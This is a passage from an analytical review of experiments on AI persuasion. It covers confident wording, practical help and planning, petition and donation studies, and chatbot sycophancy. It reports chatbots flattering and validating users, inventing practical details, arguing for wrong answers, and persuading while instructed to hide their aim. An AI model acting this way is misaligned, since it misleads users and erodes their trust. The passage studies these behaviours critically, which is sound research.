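The decline came mainly from questions on which the models argued for the incorrect answer. On these, compliance with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question. On questions where Claude argued for the correct answer, it fell by 0.45 points per question, which could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also measured later compliance after a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while the persuader argued against it. Compliance with Claude was then 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders,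 the rates were nearly the same (59.1% and 60.0%).

Research on confident speakers would predict this, since a persuader who sounds sure is convincing until someone catches a mistake, and quiz takers had several chances to catch one. But the models' style was also more repetitive than the humans', so people may simply have begun to recognise a sales pitch. When Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repeated rhetorical features, it found 5.3 per conversation for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans.

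Recognising that the persuader was an AI is a less likely explanation. About half of the people with a human persuader wrongly believed they were talking to an AI, and they complied no less than the others. Their compliance also didn't fall significantly when persuaders argued for incorrect answers.

### How much did the wording explain?

Liu and colleagues told Claude to write concisely and casually, and even to make occasional typos. It still wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and its messages were harder to read, with a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8.2 compared with 3.5. Claude's sentences were 5.5 words longer on average, which accounts for about 2.2 of the 4.7-grade difference under the Flesch–Kincaid formula. The remaining 2.5 came from words with more syllables. The analysis of persuasion did not include readability.

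It did include total word count, the densities of maximizers, boosters and hedges, and sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording was. The table shows the model that estimated all five at once. As in the earlier mediation arithmetic, *a* is how much Claude differed from the humans on a feature, *b* is how strongly that feature was associated with compliance, and their product is the indirect effect. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

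| Feature | *a* | *b* | Indirect effect (points) | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count over the quiz | +622 | 0.008 | 4.84 | 0.12 |
| Maximizers per 100 words | +0.15 | 9.77 | 1.41 | 0.005 |
| Boosters per 100 words | −0.46 | −0.59 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Hedges per 100 words | −0.60 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment | −0.02 | 10.93 | −0.17 | 0.30 |
| All five together | | | 6.20 | 0.06 |
| Direct effect | | | 1.73 | 0.63 |

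In this model, Claude's total lead is 6.20 + 1.73 = 7.93 points. Only the path through maximizers is significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude's advantage may be related to its willingness to make extremely confident claims, and that verbosity alone is not enough.

The second conclusion is stronger than the figures support. The estimate for word count is more than three times that for maximizers, and would explain 61% of Claude's lead, compared with 18% for maximizers. It isn't significant because it is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 10.9 points, so the data are compatible with length explaining none of the lead or all of it. When Liu and colleagues analysed word count without the other features, its indirect effect was 6.5 points and borderline significant.

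The estimate for length is imprecise because Claude nearly always wrote more than the humans did. If the type of persuader had completely determined length, the data couldn't have separated the effect of length from the effect of talking to Claude. The quiz came close to this. The difference of 622 words is 51 times its standard error, which implies that the type of persuader accounted for about 79% of the variation in word count. This makes the estimate of *b* for length more than twice as uncertain as it would have been if Claude and the humans had written equally long messages. For maximizers, the type of persuader accounted for only about a tenth of the variation, so most of it was among people who had the same kind of persuader.

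The path through maximizers has a different problem, which is that maximizers were rare. An additional 0.15 per 100 words comes to about one extra maximizer over the roughly 700 words that Claude wrote during a quiz. A single extra "totally" across ten questions is unlikely to have raised compliance by 1.4 points. The maximizers are probably a sign of something else about the conversation.

The list contains only eight words: "absolutely", "completely", "entirely", "extremely", "fully", "perfectly", "totally" and "ultimately". It leaves out "definitely", although Liu and colleagues give that word as an example of a maximizer and Claude uses it repeatedly in the conversations they publish. The eight words may indicate a generally forceful style that includes many other signs of confidence, in which case certainty as a whole could matter more than the 1.41 points suggest.

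Persuaders may also use maximizers such as "absolutely" because the quiz taker has already accepted their answer. A word count can't distinguish "absolutely, you've got it", written after the quiz taker agrees, from "it is absolutely the other one", written to persuade them.

The DeepSeek results partly support Liu and colleagues' interpretation. The path through maximizers was again significant, at 1.61 points, and so was the path through boosters, at 0.96. But DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude and was less persuasive, so something else about its messages must have made them less persuasive. The analysis is also hard to interpret because it puts DeepSeek 0.75 points behind the humans, whereas the simple averages put it 3.2 points ahead.

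### The conflict with the 2026 contests

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the same three kinds of marker in their contests between AI and expert humans. The AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce its lead.

Maximizers could still help persuade people, but they can't explain the AI's lead if the AI used fewer of them than humans did. Suppose each additional maximizer per 100 words added 9.8 points, as in the quiz, and the AI used 0.1 fewer per 100 words than the humans did. This would reduce the AI's lead by about one point, so adjusting for it would increase a five-point lead to six. Both results could therefore be correct, with maximizers helping Claude in the quiz and slightly holding back the AI in the later contests.

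There is some reason to expect confidence to persuade more in a quiz than in a political debate. A quiz question has a correct answer, and someone who doesn't know it mainly needs to judge whether their partner does. The partner's confidence is useful evidence of that. A dispute over whether to keep the monarchy is partly about values, so a speaker's certainty is weak evidence of which side is right.

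The AI also had more room to make a case in the later contests, where the models wrote nearly 300 words at a time and were told to supply information. A message full of figures needs fewer words like "absolutely". In the quiz, Claude had two or three short messages per question and was told to get straight to the point, so it had to rely more on assertion. The later contests also used newer models, and the human opponents included debaters, who may express themselves more forcefully than people recruited for a quiz.

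The quiz result may also have been a coincidence, or may have reflected something Liu and colleagues didn't measure. They hadn't planned the mediation analysis in advance, and they examined several features before settling on maximizers.

Claude in the quiz and the AI in the later contests both used fewer hedges than humans did. Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this should help, but hedges didn't predict compliance in the quiz, and adjusting for them didn't reduce the AI's lead in the contests. Crude word lists may partly explain this. Liu and colleagues' list of hedges includes "about", "would" and "should", which often express no doubt, and "largely" is on both their hedge list and their booster list. Counting many words that aren't hedges tends to hide any real effect, so avoiding hedges may give models a small advantage that these analyses missed.

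The quiz results don't show what Claude's additional 622 words contributed. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both the number of claims and the number of words in one model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Liu and colleagues didn't count claims, so their word count may partly measure how much evidence people received. In one of their examples, the question is which famous picture Edvard Munch painted. The human persuader claims to know Munch well and names *The Scream*. Claude writes that it is "definitely" *The Scream*, but also describes the distorted face and orange sky and says the picture sold for about 120 million at auction. The quiz taker mentions the price in their reply.

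## Practical help with carrying out a decision

In the UBC experiment, logistical support had the strongest positive correlation with persuasion of any feature (0.45 across all conversations). One suggestion was to turn vegan cooking into a game in which the family guesses what is in its favourite dishes. The game makes a vegan diet easier to follow, but it isn't a reason to adopt one.

Practical help could persuade people by removing an obstacle. Someone who likes electric cars but can't afford a new one may change their mind on hearing about a cheap used one. Practical details also make an action easier to picture, as "lentil curry on Mondays" does for "eat less meat". They can turn a wish into a plan with a time and a place, which is harder to forget or put off. They may also signal expertise, because an advisor who knows which dealers sell used electric cars probably knows something about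 batteries too.

These explanations lead to different predictions. Removing an obstacle should help only people who face it, while a display of knowledge could impress people who have no use for the details. A plan should affect what people do more than what they believe.

Practical help also overlaps with the number of claims, because details such as prices and brands are claims a fact-checker can look up. The invented examples below show this overlap.

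| | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Practical help | "Used electric cars start at about £6,000." | "Start with one vegan dinner a week." |
| Other persuasion | "Beef produces about ten times the emissions of chicken." | "You would feel proud of yourself." |

A count of fact-checkable claims includes everything in the "checkable" column, including prices and brand names. If these details persuade people because they are practical help, that effect would be wrongly attributed to factual claims. The UBC study counted logistical support but not fact-checkable claims, so it could make the opposite mistake and attribute the effect of factual claims to logistical support.

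### Vaccination appointments and maps

The best-known evidence that practical details change behaviour comes from *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (Leventhal, Singer and Jones, 1965). The study varied how frightening a message about tetanus was and whether it came with a specific plan for getting vaccinated. Frightening messages improved attitudes to vaccination and strengthened intentions to get vaccinated, but it was the plan that increased actual vaccinations.

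*Beyond good intentions*, a review of research on planning by Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2015), describes a vaccination study of final-year students at Yale. Of the students with a plan for getting vaccinated, 28% did so, compared with 3% of those who received only encouragement and information about the vaccine and its availability on campus.

Leventhal and colleagues found that people needed to feel some alarm before they would act, but that the amount of fear made no difference to whether they got vaccinated against tetanus. However, Stern's *Anticipated Efficacy and Difficulty of Action as Determinants of Reactions* (1970) lists two other tetanus experiments from the 1960s in which stronger fear did lead to more vaccinations.

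In the Yale plan, the researchers asked students to look through their weekly schedule and choose a convenient time to visit the health centre, and gave them a list of vaccination times and a campus map. Because the plan combined these steps, the result can't show which of them mattered, but later field experiments tested some of them separately.

*Increasing influenza vaccination rates via low cost messaging interventions* (Baskin, 2018) tested the effect of adding a map to emails about free flu clinics. A US university emailed 30,748 students and staff, and half of the emails ended with a campus map that marked the clinics with red stars. The map raised the vaccination rate from about 32% to about 34%. Reminders about how ill people might feel or how much work they might miss made no detectable difference, and neither did a raffle for $100 gift certificates.

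The map contained no addresses or opening times, and everyone could find the clinics by clicking a link in the email. New information therefore can't explain the map's effect. The map saved people a click, and Baskin thinks it also made them notice how convenient the clinics were.

Rogers and colleagues describe a second experiment, which tested the effect of planning alone by giving everyone the same practical details. More than 3,000 employees of an American company received a letter with the date, time and place of a free flu clinic at work. Some of the letters also had a box where employees could write when they planned to go. The box raised the vaccination rate from 33% to 37%, and by 8 percentage points at sites where the clinic was open for only one day.

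Planning questions also helped in conversation. Before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania, an ordinary phone call encouraging people to vote raised turnout by 2.0 percentage points. The same call with three extra questions (when they would vote, where they would be coming from and how they would get there) raised it by 4.1 points.

These gains are far smaller than the 25-point difference at Yale, so the Yale result is a poor guide to what practical help usually achieves. A chatbot might do better than a letter because it can ask when someone is free and suggest a time, but the field experiments don't test this.

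They also did little to make the task easier. Stern's own experiment varied the difficulty. Participants read about the danger of a painful noise and could take a painkiller to protect themselves. Stern told some of them that they would have to go without food and drink for one hour after taking it, and told others ten hours. People who had read a frightening message were more willing to take the painkiller when the wait was shorter. This supports the idea that removing obstacles changes behaviour, but a persuader can rarely change the task and usually has to point out an easier way of doing it.

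### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced the term "implementation intention" for a plan that ties an action to a situation, such as "If it is Monday evening, then I will cook lentils." According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, researchers think such plans help people notice the situation more readily when it arises, and that the situation then brings the planned action to mind.

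An often-cited 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies estimated the benefit of if-then plans at 0.65 standard deviations. More recent estimates are lower. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, cite a much larger analysis of 642 comparisons, which found an effect of 0.43 in the 373 comparisons classed as true if-then plans. If the results follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.43 means that about two thirds of people with a plan do better than the average person without one.

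Even this estimate may be too high for everyday use. Melum and Martiny-Huenger argue that the selection favoured laboratory studies in which researchers supplied the plan. They pooled 12 comparisons of adults trying to eat more fruit and vegetables, and found that those who made if-then plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day than those given the same encouragement without a plan.

Self-reports may also exaggerate the benefit of planning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites earlier research in which planning had effects of 0.14 to 0.37 on objectively measured health behaviour, but 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported behaviour. Small studies can inflate the estimates too. In *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, the average effect fell from 0.31 to 0.18 without the small studies that had unusually large effects,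 although it rose to 0.52 without the studies at high risk of bias. Planning helps on average, but it's less clear how much it helps outside research settings.

The benefit of a plan also depends on how strongly the person intends to act, as Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer found in *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions*. Rogers and colleagues likewise conclude that working out when, where and how to do something won't help people who don't intend to do it.

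Planning therefore probably doesn't explain how models change people's views on immigration. It is a more plausible explanation for the UBC topics, where the personas were already considering the decision. But much of what the UBC researchers counted as logistical support wasn't a plan. For example, recommending a Nissan doesn't tell someone when to visit a dealer. Research on planning therefore supports only part of the explanation.

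### Persuading people to sign a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether the methods that change attitudes also change behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, language models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The models were told not to reveal this aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and submit the form.

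The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the models' prompts, one of which told the model to supply facts and evidence about the issue. Similar instructions had been the most persuasive in the 2025 Science study. The table compares this information prompt with the others.

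| | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment | +0.20 standard deviations | +0.07 standard deviations |
| Signing, first experiment | +12 points | +13 points |
| Signing, second experiment | +16 points | +20 points |

The prompt to give information about the issue changed attitudes more than the other prompts did, but it did not increase signing more than they did. Similarly, across conditions in the first experiment, how much people felt they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing.

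The second experiment compared eight strategies, including one that told the model to help people form an if-then plan. This planning prompt raised signing by 21.2 points, compared with 16.2 for information about the issue. A prompt that asked people for increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6 points. The most effective prompt, at 23.7 points, described all the strategies and let the model choose among them.

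The evidence that planning beats information is modest. The measured difference was 5.0 points, but about 1,000 people received each prompt, so the margin of error for a difference between two prompts could be as large as 4.4 points. With eight prompts, some pairs will also differ by chance. Statistical tests show that the strategies weren't all equally effective, but Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise how small the differences were.

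It is also unclear why planning would help here, since people could sign as soon as the conversation ended and had little to remember or schedule. Planning prompts usually add less when a task is easy. The prompt may have worked because discussing when and how to sign presupposed that the person would sign, or because it kept the conversation on signing instead of the issue.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared each condition's effect on support with its effect on signing and found almost no correlation (0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second). With so few conditions, these estimates are very imprecise. Their 95% intervals, calculated with Fisher's transformation, run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate or even strong relationship remains possible. The randomised comparison of prompts is better evidence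 that attitudes and actions respond to different things.

Exploratory analyses suggest this is partly because the models changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. Political scientists call these effects persuasion and mobilisation. Supporters have little reason to change their opinion but may not have got round to signing, which fits the finding that practical help works best for people who already want to act.

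The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether practical help gives models an advantage over people.

### Raising money against professional canvassers

Study 4 in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK at raising money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After a typed conversation, persuadees could donate any part of a £1 bonus they had earned in the study.

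Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude increased the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus (about 21 pence), and talking to a canvasser increased it by 6.6% of the bonus, a difference of 14.7 percentage points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 points higher with Claude, and those who gave donated 12.9 points more of the bonus.

The persuadees then rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging donations. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The gap was largest for help with forming a plan, at 15.0 points on a 100-point scale. It was 12.6 points for building commitment and 10.3 for explaining what a donation would achieve.

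These ratings are weak evidence that practical help raised the donations. The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about the effect of individual donations, not to help people plan. Donating a bonus also takes almost no planning. The 15.0 points measure a difference between Claude and the canvassers, so they don't show that planning was Claude's most noticeable strength, because the canvassers may have scored poorly on it.

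Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the ratings describe how people perceived their partner, not what the partner did, and that people who felt convinced may have given higher scores for everything. The ratings still have some value. In the petition study, where researchers asked about the same seven mechanisms, conversations generally scored highest on the mechanism their prompt was meant to use. But counting the practical suggestions in the transcripts would be a better test.

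The donation study also fits the explanation based on the number of claims. Facts about what a donation can buy are checkable, and Claude didn't have to keep to human length or speed. Information about an issue had little extra effect on petition signing, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because Claude gave people information about the action itself. A fact such as "£1 pays for a child's school meal" is both a claim and a reason to think a small donation is worthwhile.

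About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning persuadees another £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations, and the difference between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0). Claude's original lead had therefore mostly or entirely disappeared. This is at most weak evidence against practical help as an explanation, because a plan for making one donation has no further use once the person has donated. Helping someone set up a monthly payment might have a longer effect, but the study didn't test this.

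### Who asks for practical help

The correlation between logistical support and persuasion in the UBC experiment may partly reflect reverse causation, with people receiving more practical advice because they are already changing their minds. People who are half convinced tend to ask where to start, while people who are unconvinced raise objections.

Suppose twenty people are being urged to adopt a vegan diet, and ten are warming to the idea. These ten ask about shops and recipes, and each receives ten sentences of practical advice. The other ten argue about protein, and each receives three. Suppose also that the advice has no effect, so the interested people would have raised their ratings by 2 points without it and the reluctant people would not have changed theirs. An analyst comparing the two groups would still find that each additional sentence of advice was associated with 2 / 7 = 0.29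 points more persuasion.

Reverse causation could also affect the comparison between GPT-4 and the human persuaders. The researchers assigned the conversations at random, so GPT-4's persuadees shouldn't have been more willing at the start. But if its arguments convinced them halfway through, they would then have asked for practical advice and received it. GPT-4's extra logistical support could therefore be partly a result of its persuasiveness. In that case, logistical support wouldn't be a true mediator, and multiplying *a* by *b* would overstate its contribution.

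This is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some human persuaders couldn't answer practical questions, so they would have given less logistical support even to people who wanted it. But the study recorded persuadees' ratings only before and after the conversation, so it can't show whether the advice or the change of mind came first. Asking for a rating after every turn would help, as would noting whether the persuadee had requested each piece of advice.

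Planning research has faced the same problem. Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, found that people completed difficult goals about three times as often when they had made a plan for them. This study was correlational, and people may make plans mainly for the goals they care about most, so the researchers followed it with an experiment. The studies of flu letters, calls to voters and petition prompts also avoid the problem, because they randomly assigned people to receive help with planning.

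Practical help may lead people to act, while people who already want to act may also be more likely to ask for it. If the help works best for people who already want to act, those who ask are the most likely to benefit. The correlation between getting help and acting would then make the advice look more effective than it would be for someone who hadn't asked.

### When the details are wrong

Language models sometimes invent practical details or give outdated ones, which is why Chockkalingam and colleagues call logistical support a "double-edged sword". Hearing about an opportunity that doesn't exist may help persuade someone during the conversation, but they may later waste time looking for it and lose trust in the advisor.

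People don't seem to notice many errors during a conversation. In the 2026 contests about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and persuadees' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuadees' feeling that they had learned a lot. Both kinds were also about equally associated with persuasion, whereas in the last of the 2025 experiments, inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing to it.

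People are more likely to discover errors in practical details than in claims about policy. Few people will check a figure for the cost of the state pension, but anyone who visits a dealer will find out whether it sells the car the chatbot recommended. The more details a chatbot gives, the more likely the user is to find a mistake. If each of seven details has a 90% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all seven are correct is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Someone who acts on all of them is therefore slightly more likely than not to find at least one mistake.

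How much a mistake harms a persuader depends on what happens before the person finds it. A fundraiser who has already received a donation loses little, at least until the next appeal. Someone trying to change a person's diet needs them to keep following the advice for months, and a recommended product that turns out to contain milk could undo the effect. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people complied less with Claude on later questions after it had argued against an answer they were sure of, which suggests that lost credibility can spread to other subjects. The UBC experiment ended before persuadees could act on any advice, so its ratings reflect any persuasive effect of practical details but not how much wrong details might later have reduced trust.

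## Agreement, validation and pleasantries

Shwartz's last reason for GPT-4's success was that it agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries, which made the conversation more enjoyable. Whether agreement helps depends on what the persuader agrees with, because agreeing with the view they are trying to change would seem to leave it unchanged.

### Four kinds of agreeable reply

Suppose someone writes, "I like electric cars, but I'm scared of running out of charge with the kids in the back." A persuader who wants them to buy one could reply agreeably in four ways.

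| Behaviour | Possible reply | Can the persuader still recommend the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Thanks for telling me that." | Yes |
| Acknowledging the concern | "That would worry most parents." | Yes |
| Praising the person | "You're clearly putting your family first." | Yes |
| Giving way | "You're right, an electric car isn't for you." | No |

A persuader can use politeness, acknowledgement or praise to lead into an argument, for example that a family rarely drives further than a fifth of an electric car's range. Giving way on the main point ends the attempt, but the persuader can concede a smaller one, such as that charging takes longer than filling a tank, and still recommend the car.

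Studies often count these behaviours together. Validation in the UBC experiment covered agreement, understanding and support, so it could include both "that would worry most parents" and "you're right, it isn't for you". Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is just as broad. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, views or self-image. In one of its examples, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user while contradicting them.

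Chatbots often wrongly admit to mistakes when someone challenges them, according to *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on the risks of chatbots for individual users. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarises tests of three older models on questions about mathematics and medicine, where 58% of the interactions showed sycophancy. Some of these were harmless, because the user was right and the model had been wrong. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group, by contrast, used a model that defended its answer harder the more they pushed. Researchers instruct models in persuasion experiments to argue for a particular position, which probably makes the models less likely to give it up.

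### How agreeableness could persuade

The simplest explanation for why agreeableness persuades is that people tend to go along with those they like. Some persuaders therefore use ingratiation, meaning compliments, agreement and small favours that win someone's goodwill. If this explanation is right, friendliness should help a weak case about as much as a strong one.

Agreeableness could also make people less defensive. Someone whose view is challenged may spend the conversation defending it, but may have less need to if the persuader has already acknowledged that their worry is reasonable. Psychologists use the term conversational receptiveness for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. The reduced defensiveness should matter mostly for people who disagree with the persuader, since the rest have nothing to defend.

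A third possibility is that people take advice more seriously from someone who seems to understand them. If an advisor knows that Ethan has two young children and a teacher's salary, Ethan has some reason to think the advice accounts for both. Feeling understood should therefore matter more in personal decisions than in a debate about the monarchy. In the 2026 contests, limiting the length and speed of the AI's responses lowered its ratings for making people feel understood, but it lowered its ratings for strength of argument more.

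People who receive a concession may feel they owe one in return. A persuader who admits that electric cars are slow to charge may find the other person readier to admit that they are cheap to run. Compliments alone wouldn't have this effect, because they don't involve conceding a point.

### Strengthening a view and changing it

Experiments on sycophancy usually study a chatbot that takes the user's side, so they measure whether it strengthens a view the user already holds. On a 0 to 100 scale of support for gun control, a supporter who moves from 70 to 75 has become more extreme. A persuader arguing against gun control needs to move that person down towards 50 or below. A chatbot could be very good at strengthening people's views without being able to weaken or reverse them.

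In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot, except for a control group that chatted about cats and dogs. Some chatbots were instructed to validate the person's view and others to question it. According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o with neither instruction did not significantly increase extremity.

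The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of validation and information. As Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, some of the validating and questioning chatbots supplied facts, and others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the questioning one. Without facts, the two groups' views did not detectably differ in extremity. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

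This is evidence against liking as the main reason people change their views, at least in a short political conversation. People liked being validated, but the choice of facts changed their views. The result also suggests a problem for studies that only correlate ratings with persuasion, because a chatbot that validates people and gives them one-sided facts will score well on both enjoyment and influence.

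People also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. People may resist persuasion when they suspect an agenda, so seeming fair might help an agreeable persuader. But the validating chatbots agreed with people about the issue itself, which a persuader on the other side can't do. The experiments don't show whether thanking someone or acknowledging their worry would have made an opposing chatbot seem less biased.

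In one experiment from a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people recalled a real personal conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse. People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

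Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version of the AI because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, the experiment does not show whether agreement hardened people's views. The gap could have arisen because the agreeing AI convinced people they were right, because the disapproving AI convinced them they were wrong, or both. If much of it came from the disapproving AI, the result would be an example of persuasion by disagreement.

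People trusted the agreeing version more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. These preferences could matter in ordinary life even if agreement itself changes nobody's mind, because a persuader can only influence people who keep talking to it. A nine-minute experiment with paid participants would miss this effect, since they would stay whether or not the model agreed with them.

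### Agreement through selected evidence

A chatbot can also strengthen a user's belief without praise, by choosing examples that fit the belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models this mathematically, assuming that a sycophantic AI draws its examples from the distribution that the user's hypothesis implies, *p*(*d* | *h*\*), instead of from the true process. A perfectly rational person who mistakes these examples for a fair sample will become surer of a false belief.

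Suppose a hidden rule allows any whole number, but a user suspects that it allows only even ones and thinks the two rules are equally likely. Asked for examples, the AI gives only even numbers. A random example would be even half the time under the true rule and every time under the user's rule, so each even number doubles the odds the user gives to the wrong rule. After three, those odds are 8 to 1, and the user is 89% confident in the wrong rule. Three random examples would have had an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of including an odd number, which would have disproved the guess.

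In an experiment based on this idea, an ordinary GPT chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. The 105 people who used the ordinary chatbot became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds. As in the political conversations, the influence came from what people learned, and they would have had no reason to feel flattered.

### Does friendliness make criticism easier to accept?

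Cheng and colleagues tested whether a friendly manner makes an unwelcome message more persuasive. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute and read a single AI reply. The reply either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, in a tone that was either neutral or warm, with phrases like "I'm here for you".

Taking the person's side raised their rating of how right they were by about two points out of seven. A warm tone made no significant difference, and it didn't significantly change the effect of criticism either. If warmth lowered people's defences, friendly criticism should have been more convincing than neutral criticism. But people had little reason to be defensive about a dispute they had only imagined, and a single reply gave them hardly any time to form an attachment.

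Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, examined conversations about decisions that mostly involved real money. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included choosing investments, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes first.

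One chatbot imitated an ordinary consumer product, while the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The researchers counted how many of the considerations each chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, and measured the gap between the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

| | Considerations on the participant's side | Gap between the two groups (standard deviations) |
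|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot flattered people and mostly supported their leanings, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the narrowing was too small to distinguish from zero. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

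Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that flattery makes people more willing to consider opposing arguments and found none. Of the three signs of sycophancy they measured, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people moved from their leaning, and flattery predicted it least. People moved further when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. The number of questions it asked made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that encouraging people to talk makes them easier to influence.

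These comparisons between conversations are correlational, and the extra instruction increased flattery, agreement and one-sided arguments together. The chatbots also weren't told to change anyone's mind. Still, the experiment illustrates how agreeableness can reduce persuasion. The ordinary chatbot moved people because more than a third of what it raised went against their leaning, and most of that influence disappeared when it agreed with them more.

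An AI can also gain people's trust without changing their opinions much. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) on attitudes to self-driving vehicles, in which an AI that agreed without flattering gained more trust, but people's attitudes stayed largely the same.

### "I understand your perspective"

Models use a good deal of validating language even when their task is to disagree. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) asked three older models, including GPT-3.5, to change the minds of people who had posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. They compared the models' replies with successful human replies, using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which treats language as a way to reach mutual understanding as well as to pass on information.

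Software scored each reply for nine social purposes, such as sharing knowledge, offering support or pointing out similarities. Nearly all of the models' replies expressed what the software classed as trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". In the successful human replies, trust was the second rarest of the nine. Knowledge (84% higher odds) and similarity (58% higher odds) distinguished successful human replies from other human replies. The models' replies were less likely than the successful human ones to contain either.

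Trust may be rare in successful replies because people on the forum seldom express it, so its rarity doesn't show that it fails to persuade. When a post appealed to its writer's group identity, replies that expressed trust were 38% more likely to change the writer's mind. This fits the idea that acknowledgement reduces defensiveness, because people are likely to be most defensive about their own group. But this is one of many combinations that Dönmez and Falenska examined, and the successful replies may have come from more skilful writers.

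They also showed crowdworkers 100 of the posts, each with a successful human reply and one from GPT-3.5. In 83% of cases, a majority thought the GPT-3.5 reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. The human reply had changed the poster's mind, but nobody knows whether the GPT-3.5 reply would have. The result shows that models sound persuasive to onlookers. Validating language may contribute to that impression, but the preference for GPT-3.5 stayed about the same whatever mixture of trust and knowledge the two replies contained.

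Models aren't consistently more flattering than people in everyday conversations. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered requests for information or advice. The study looked for 40 persuasive techniques in these answers and in popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic were by far the most common technique, appearing in 69% of the models' messages and 23% of the human comments.

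Encouragement and alliance building (presenting the two sides as partners) were each about 9 percentage points more common in the models' messages than in people's. Message length may explain some of the difference in encouragement, as with the UBC counts. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, appeals to logic rose further, to 77%, and invitations to reflect nearly disappeared. Compliments were about equally common from models and people, so they probably can't explain why models persuade more, although models may behave differently in a persuasive campaign than when someone asks them for advice.

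### Trust over a week of messages

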